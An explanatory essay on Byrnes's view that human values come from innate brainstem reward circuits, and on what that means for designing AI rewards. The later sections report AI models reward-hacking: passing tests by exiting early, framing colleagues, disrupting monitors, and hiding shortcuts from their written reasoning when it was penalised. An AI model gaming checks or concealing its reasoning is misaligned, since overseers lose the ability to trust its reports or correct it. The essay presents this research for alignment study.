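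The time needed to copy human sympathy depends on how complicated the innate circuits behind it are. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guessed that describing all the brain's reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. But he also says in *Two subsystems* that the circuits for altruism could be "a frightfully complicated mess". Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution put most of its detailed instructions there, but also suggests copying them could be slow.

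Copying sympathy alone wouldn't be enough to make an AI safe. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that people who find a friend's suffering unpleasant can feel better by looking away, or by deciding that the victim is an enemy or not really a person. Sympathy also gives people some motive to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. He thinks the wish for approval usually stops them, so an AI with sympathy but no wish for approval might behave much worse than a typical person.

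### Whether empathy comes free

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that sympathy appears without anyone adding it. If he is right, the argument that developers will leave it out fails. He reasoned that a brain represents "I am in pain" and "Ahmed is in pain" in similar ways because both involve pain, so a predictor that has learned to treat the first as bad will tend to treat the second as bad too. Evolution could strengthen or restrict this tendency but wouldn't have had to create it.

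Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that tofu and feta look alike, so someone who loves tofu might have good feelings about feta before trying it. After the first bite, that person learns a separate value for each food. Likewise, Ahmed's pain doesn't hurt Zoe's hand, so her predictors should soon learn that it is harmless to her. In the dessert calculation, ordinary desserts would cancel the misplaced enthusiasm in the same way.

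This is why the attention shift matters in his account of compassion. He proposes that the predictor of Zoe's own displeasure learns only while she is attending to her own body, so it never gets the correction that would make it ignore Ahmed's pain. Byrnes and Millidge both think that empathy reuses predictions about oneself, but they disagree about whether it would last without a special mechanism to protect it.

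Another commenter suggested that empathy could last if other people's wellbeing kept predicting one's own, as it does for a small child who depends on her parents. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits and beliefs once their situation changes, so they should lose this kind of empathy when they become independent. An experiment described by USC Dornsife seems to contradict this. Participants came to care more about a person whose joy had become linked to rewards for themselves, and the feeling lasted after the rewards stopped. But the participants already had whatever innate social drives people have. Byrnes suggests that good experiences with someone may lead the innate circuits to class that person as a friend, in which case his theory also predicts lasting care. Researchers could test the two accounts by training artificial learners with purely selfish rewards and checking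 how long any concern for others lasts.

### Hawkins and the cortex without goals

Hawkins draws a much more reassuring conclusion from a similar division of the brain. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes paraphrases the argument by comparing the cortex to a map on a table. Hawkins attributes greed and the urge to survive to older parts of the brain, and he wants to copy only the cortex, so he sees little reason to expect a dangerous machine.

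Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone has no goals, but objects that nobody plans to build one alone. Hawkins also expects future machines to have something that does the job of the brain's older parts, but he says little about how to design it, and that design determines whether the machine is safe. Even a machine that only explores household objects needs some way to choose what to touch next. Leaving out an urge to survive isn't enough to make a machine safe, since the AI with the bank balance would have a reason to stay switched on without one.

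Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that "we", the intelligent model in the neocortex, are trapped with an old brain that could ruin our plans for a better future. But if the neocortex has no values, it can't prefer a better future. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins assigns motives people are proud of, such as curiosity about the universe, to the cortex and motives like hunger to the brainstem. Byrnes thinks both come from innate circuits.

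Hawkins's argument works better for a narrower machine that only predicts its inputs and answers questions. Such a machine might have no goals of its own. Its safety would then depend on nobody connecting it to a reward and letting it act, and people would have strong reasons to do both.

### Shard theory

Turner is encouraged that the genome has difficulty pointing at learned concepts. Most people care about their friends, even though genes can't point at the concept of a friend. In his essay, he says at least one of three things must be true: the genome has found a way to point at learned concepts that programmers could also find, it has a way that they can't copy, or it mostly can't point at them at all. He favours the last. Human values would then have to come from fairly simple rewards and learning rules, which programmers can also write.

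*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a general account of how values form. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it, so a person ends up with many separate values, or "shards", each of which influences decisions in the situations that formed it. A person whose brain rewards sweetness comes to care about cake, friends' birthdays and perhaps baking, but doesn't usually care about the reward signal itself. Turner makes this point in one of the series' essays, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He also notes that people don't usually want to tamper with their own reward signals, and that their values survive big changes in how they understand the world. For instance, someone who loves a dog still loves it after learning that dogs are made of cells.

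This shows that crude rewards can produce stable concern for others, but not that most crude rewards will. People have one particular set of innate drives, which evolution adjusted over a very long time in animals that lived in groups. The sociopaths Byrnes knew suggest that even a modest change to those drives can leave someone with little concern for others. Shard theory therefore gives a reason to study which human drives produce good values, but little reason to expect good values from a drive to raise a bank balance.

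*The heritability of human values* makes a different objection, that genes influence people's values more than shard theory seems to allow. This is less of a problem than it looks, because genes that made someone's response to eye contact slightly stronger or weaker could affect how much she cares about approval without encoding any opinion about approval itself.

People also learn many values from language and the rules of the groups they live in. If those matter as much as innate rewards, developers would also have to choose well the language and social rules the machine learns from. Byrnes agrees that culture matters, but argues that innate drives help determine which parts of it people adopt. For example, a teenager copies the sunglasses of a classmate she admires but not those of one she despises.

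### Goals that come apart from the reward

Some critics of shard theory expect an AI's learned goals to differ from its reward in ways nobody can predict. Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever a bank's website shows a higher balance. It could come to value the money, the number on the screen, the reward signal or the kind of deal that usually raised the balance. All four values would produce much the same behaviour in training. They would lead to clearly different behaviour only once the AI had new options, such as editing the website.

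People often cite human evolution as a warning, because evolution favoured genes that left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Pope argues that this is a bad analogy because evolution didn't train anyone's values directly. It shaped the reward circuits and learning rules, which then trained each brain over a lifetime. The better comparison is between the innate rewards and the values a person learns from them. Those can differ too. Some learned values, such as a taste for cake, are close to the rewards that produced them, while others, such as a wish for world peace, are far from anything the brainstem can detect.

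Byrnes expects continued learning to narrow this gap. In *Social drives 1*, he says that a desire fades quickly unless it captures a real pattern in the reward. If so, an AI that keeps learning would gradually come to want whatever its reward function favours. That would be good if the reward function were right, but a bad one would steadily erode any good values that had formed by accident.

Shard theorists put more weight on an agent's ability to protect its current values. Someone who refuses to try heroin because she knows she would like it is preventing a reward from changing what she wants. An AI might do the same, and then its early training would matter more than its later rewards. Byrnes doubts that such protection is reliable. He compares the AI to a new president who wants to stay honest in office. She can give an honest accountant her bank passwords and ask him to report anything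 suspicious, but she can't directly control what she will want in five years.

Examples from human life support both sides. Many people keep a childhood loyalty for life, and many others give up their parents' religion or politics within a year of leaving home. An AI could also differ from people in how fast it learns and whether it can alter its own reward, so these examples are an uncertain guide to which side is right.

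### If the cortex is only partly uniform

This argument depends very little on cortical uniformity. If the cortex ran five learning algorithms, the concept of honesty would still form in a place nobody could predict. Innate content in the cortex would affect the argument more than the number of algorithms would.

| Conclusion | If cortical areas use several learning rules | If the cortex holds some innate content |
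|---|---|---|
| Programmers can't point in advance at concepts an AI has yet to learn | Still holds | Still holds, because it depends on the AI's design and not the brain's |
| Genes can't point at learned concepts | Still holds | Holds for debt or honesty, but perhaps not for faces |
| All basic human motives come from outside the cortex | Still holds | Could be false |
| Copying the learning algorithm doesn't copy human values | Still holds | Still holds, with more left to copy |

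Turner says in a footnote that human values could be out of the genome's reach even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. But he goes too far when he argues that genes couldn't make use of certain concepts forming in roughly the same place in everyone. His reason is that people born blind develop very different functional areas yet still care about others. Scans of blind people's brains suggest less difference than he assumes, since the region that responds to faces is in much the same place as in sighted people. Genes might therefore be able to connect an innate circuit to that region and get a rough signal that someone is thinking about a person. The signal would be too crude to identify a friend or a lie, but Byrnes's compassion circuit needs only a rough signal to start.

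This account would change most if evolution had pretrained much of the cortex. Some of what makes people kind might then lie in inherited patterns of cortical connections, and researchers who studied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it. The experiment on monkeys raised without seeing faces makes such pretraining less likely for faces, but nobody has run a comparable test for concern about others. Even if evolution did pretrain the cortex, an AI would not be any kinder by default, because a developer who copied the learning algorithm but started it with random connections would leave out the inherited patterns.

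## Evidence from trained AI systems and proposals for designing rewards

Developers of today's AI systems already have to decide what to reward, and a small change in the reward can greatly change what a system learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by getting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the signs swapped, the same program would become extremely good at losing. Wins are easy to check, but most of what people want from an AI is not, so a reward can favour behaviour that only looks successful. This problem, called reward hacking, makes it hard to use rewards to teach skills that people can't easily check, as Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) points out.

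### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Language models can learn to cheat for a reward even when their instructions forbid it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated an experiment that Anthropic had run on its own models. They trained four openly available models on hard programming problems and rewarded a model whenever its program passed the tests, but left three ways to pass without solving the problem. For example, the program could exit and report success before the tests had run. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all four still learned to cheat under most of the training settings.

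In another version, the researchers left the cheats out of the instructions and first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, research papers and blog posts that described the cheats. Two of the four models then learned to cheat. The researchers also ran six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the main results for those two models, each trained twice.

| Model and run | Average of all six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test | Questions about the model's aims |
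|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

Misbehaviour spread beyond programming, but very unevenly. In the first row, the "Frame Colleague" test alone accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The researchers also trained models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. The larger model clearly misbehaved more than the version trained without cheats. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the behaviour of its cheat-free version had also become slightly worse.

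*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a bigger effect between more similar tasks. Training on examples of cheating that did little harm raised successful cheating from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where it did serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised cheating from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where it required evading oversight. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so this is weaker evidence that cheating spreads to unrelated behaviour. The training also used examples rather than rewards.

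*Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. This fits one of Byrnes's main worries. A programmer may intend to punish lying, but the reward function can only punish lies that somebody detects, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. This is progress, unless the models have just become better at hiding their cheating.

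### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for cheating. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training. But signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

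If those signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the model's writing much more than its behavior.

When Google removed this pressure on the reasoning in a comparable run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Golechha and colleagues found something similar when they penalised models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, rather than for any particular content. When this penalty was high, Olmo 32B more often cheated while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

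### How far language models resemble a brain-like learner

Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting human text, and developers mostly use rewards to steer them after that training. A brain-like learner would receive rewards throughout its life, including while its concepts were still forming.

Reward hacking itself probably applies to both, because it doesn't depend on text. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes mentions an AI that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game in a way its designers didn't want.

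The spread from cheating to framing a colleague may not carry over to a brain-like learner. In two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised the misbehaviour score before the researchers had given any rewards. This may be because human writing connects cheating with other bad conduct. A brain-like learner that had read very little would lack that connection, but also the many examples of decent behaviour in human text. Byrnes expects such a learner to be much harder to align than today's language models.

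A reader of Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) thinks he gives innate drives too much credit for morality. The reader argues that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day, and that this changed through culture and reasoning, which language models can also learn from. The reader adds that Claude can already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes had anticipated this point in a footnote, where he says that science fiction already covers many cases that seem new, so they are a poor test of how a model would judge something truly unfamiliar.

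The argument from slavery is harder to answer. If people with ordinary human drives could ignore suffering in front of them, an AI with the same drives would also need a good upbringing.

### A field of reward design

Byrnes says a typical 300-page textbook on learning from reward devotes a few paragraphs to what to reward and the rest to how to maximize it. Neuroscientists who work with AI similarly focus on how rewards change the cortex and striatum, and give little attention to the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what is rewarding. Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward as a field of its own.

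One existing approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. Byrnes doubts it would work for a brain-like learner, partly because programmers would first have to find which parts of the learned network represent a person or that person's wishes.

A reader suggested letting computers search for good rewards in simulated worlds. Byrnes answered that a search is useless if every reward it considers is bad, so theory has to come first. He thinks researchers will still need trial and error to set the strength of each drive. Even then, simulation results could be misleading, since an AI might learn compassion for other AIs and remain indifferent to people.

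### Sympathy, approval and pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving an AI two rewards based on his theory of human social instincts. One would make the AI want people to feel good, and the other would make it want people to think well of it. He would probably leave out spite by having the AI's innate circuits classify everyone as a friend.

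An AI that felt only sympathy could keep people drugged, and one that only wanted admiration might brainwash them into being its fans. Byrnes hopes that approval will also produce pride, which could limit both tendencies. People enjoy imagining how others would see them, even when nobody is watching, so someone who is proud of being honest has a reason to stay honest in private.

The difficulty is getting the AI to take pride in the right things. Programmers could choose whose approval it wants, for example with software that recognises particular people. But Byrnes thinks the AI would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because appearances affect people's reactions more immediately. He prefers an indirect route, in which the AI innately dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things. It would then come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride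 in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty himself.

This plan relies on arguments and on one man's account of his own motives, not on experiments with an AI. Byrnes admits that it looks convoluted and writes of his favourite version, "I hate it and expect it to fail". The right balance is also unknown. Sympathy will override everything else if it is too strong and do nothing if it is too weak. Byrnes also worries that human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a very powerful AI might not face. He tentatively concludes that pride could survive such an imbalance of power, but only in an AI designed for it.

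Another proposal, from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, is to make AIs safe by training them to be averse to risk rather than by giving them good goals. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. A reader defends the idea in the comments on the notes, but Byrnes objects that cooperation can be risky too. Suppose a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, and a rival AI will destroy everything unless people follow this AI's honest advice. If people are less than 50 percent likely to follow it, rebelling is the safer choice. The reader thinks other incentives could make cooperation safer, and the two didn't reach agreement.

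### Rewards that depend on what the learner is thinking

Most rewards depend only on an AI's actions and their visible results. Byrnes calls these "behaviourist" rewards and argues that they will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for rules it can break undetected. Some rewards already depend on the learner's internal state, such as a curiosity reward, which can depend on how new something is to the learner. But Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so the reward has to depend on the right kind of thought.

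He illustrates what he wants with a thought experiment. A powerful being offers to give your spouse a small bubble tea if you press a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens, so far away that no one will ever find out. You would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI could be built to react the same way if its reward function could detect, from activity in its network, when the AI believed it was hurting someone.

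The main weakness is that an AI may learn to think in ways that the reward function misses. Google's accident was a crude example, in which the penalty depended on the model's reasoning, which then became less revealing. Activity inside a network may be harder to disguise than text, but training changes the activity too.

Byrnes bases a partial solution on the human brain. He thinks the brain's learned detector for other people is updated only when a real person is present. Otherwise, the brain would learn that harming absent people has no unpleasant consequences. This would explain why people still care about friends who are far away, though they could still avoid thinking about a friend's suffering.

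### Fixing desires early or updating them continually

The same question of when to learn applies to all of an AI's desires. Suppose a tutoring AI gets a reward whenever a student says she understands. If its desires keep adjusting to the reward, it will come to favour whatever makes students say they understand, including flattery and misleading simplifications. If its programmers stop the adjustment after a month, it may be left with a crude idea of understanding, such as that a student who nods has understood. Waiting longer would give it a better concept, but also more time to discover the flaws in the reward.

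There may be no right moment to stop. If "don't get caught misleading people" is easier to learn than "don't mislead people", the AI will have the wrong desire from the start.

Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) avoids some of this by waiting until the AI has learned a useful concept. Programmers would find the activity that represents "human flourishing" in its network, make that concept extremely desirable, and prevent later rewards from weakening it. But they might instead find the activity that represents someone saying the words "human flourishing". Even the right concept could change as the AI learned more. A new technology might fit some of what people mean by flourishing and conflict with the rest. People can consult their social instincts in such a case, but an AI without those instincts would have to decide another way. Byrnes has become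 more pessimistic about this plan since proposing it.

In his 2026 notes, he leans towards continual updating, partly because that is how people already live. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. He would also have it start by studying problems and advising people, so that it could help prepare for radical new technologies before they changed the world. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an AI can change its concepts just by thinking.

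Researchers can study part of this trade-off in existing models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Using it throughout a training run might show whether models learn to be honest before or after they learn to look honest. That would test one of Byrnes's main reasons for preferring an indirect route to honesty.

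### Mapping the brain's reward circuits

Researchers could also look for better rewards in the brain. In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered how to design networks and make them learn, but have done far less to explore which training signals to use. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. The study of escape in two species of deer mice shows that such comparisons can locate an innate difference, though friendliness will be harder to measure than escape behavior.

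Byrnes thinks innate circuits trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. Learned predictors later extend the response to jokes and awkward moments. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. To copy the whole process, they would need a map that includes both the innate rule and how the predictors learn to apply it to new situations.

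Animal experiments support this approach, but using the circuits to make an AI considerate is still only a proposal. Marblestone expects the necessary mapping to take more than a few years to produce results. He also warns that we might completely understand how the human brain is steered and still not know how to steer a superintelligence. He thinks Byrnes's model will have little relevance to AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning.

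Byrnes plans to start with evidence that is easier to get, the differences between people's personalities. He thinks many of these differences come from innate drives that vary in strength. If he could work out which combinations of strengths make someone truthful or respectful of other people's wishes, programmers would have a better idea of which settings to try. Upbringing also affects personality, so he would have to separate its effects from those of the drives.
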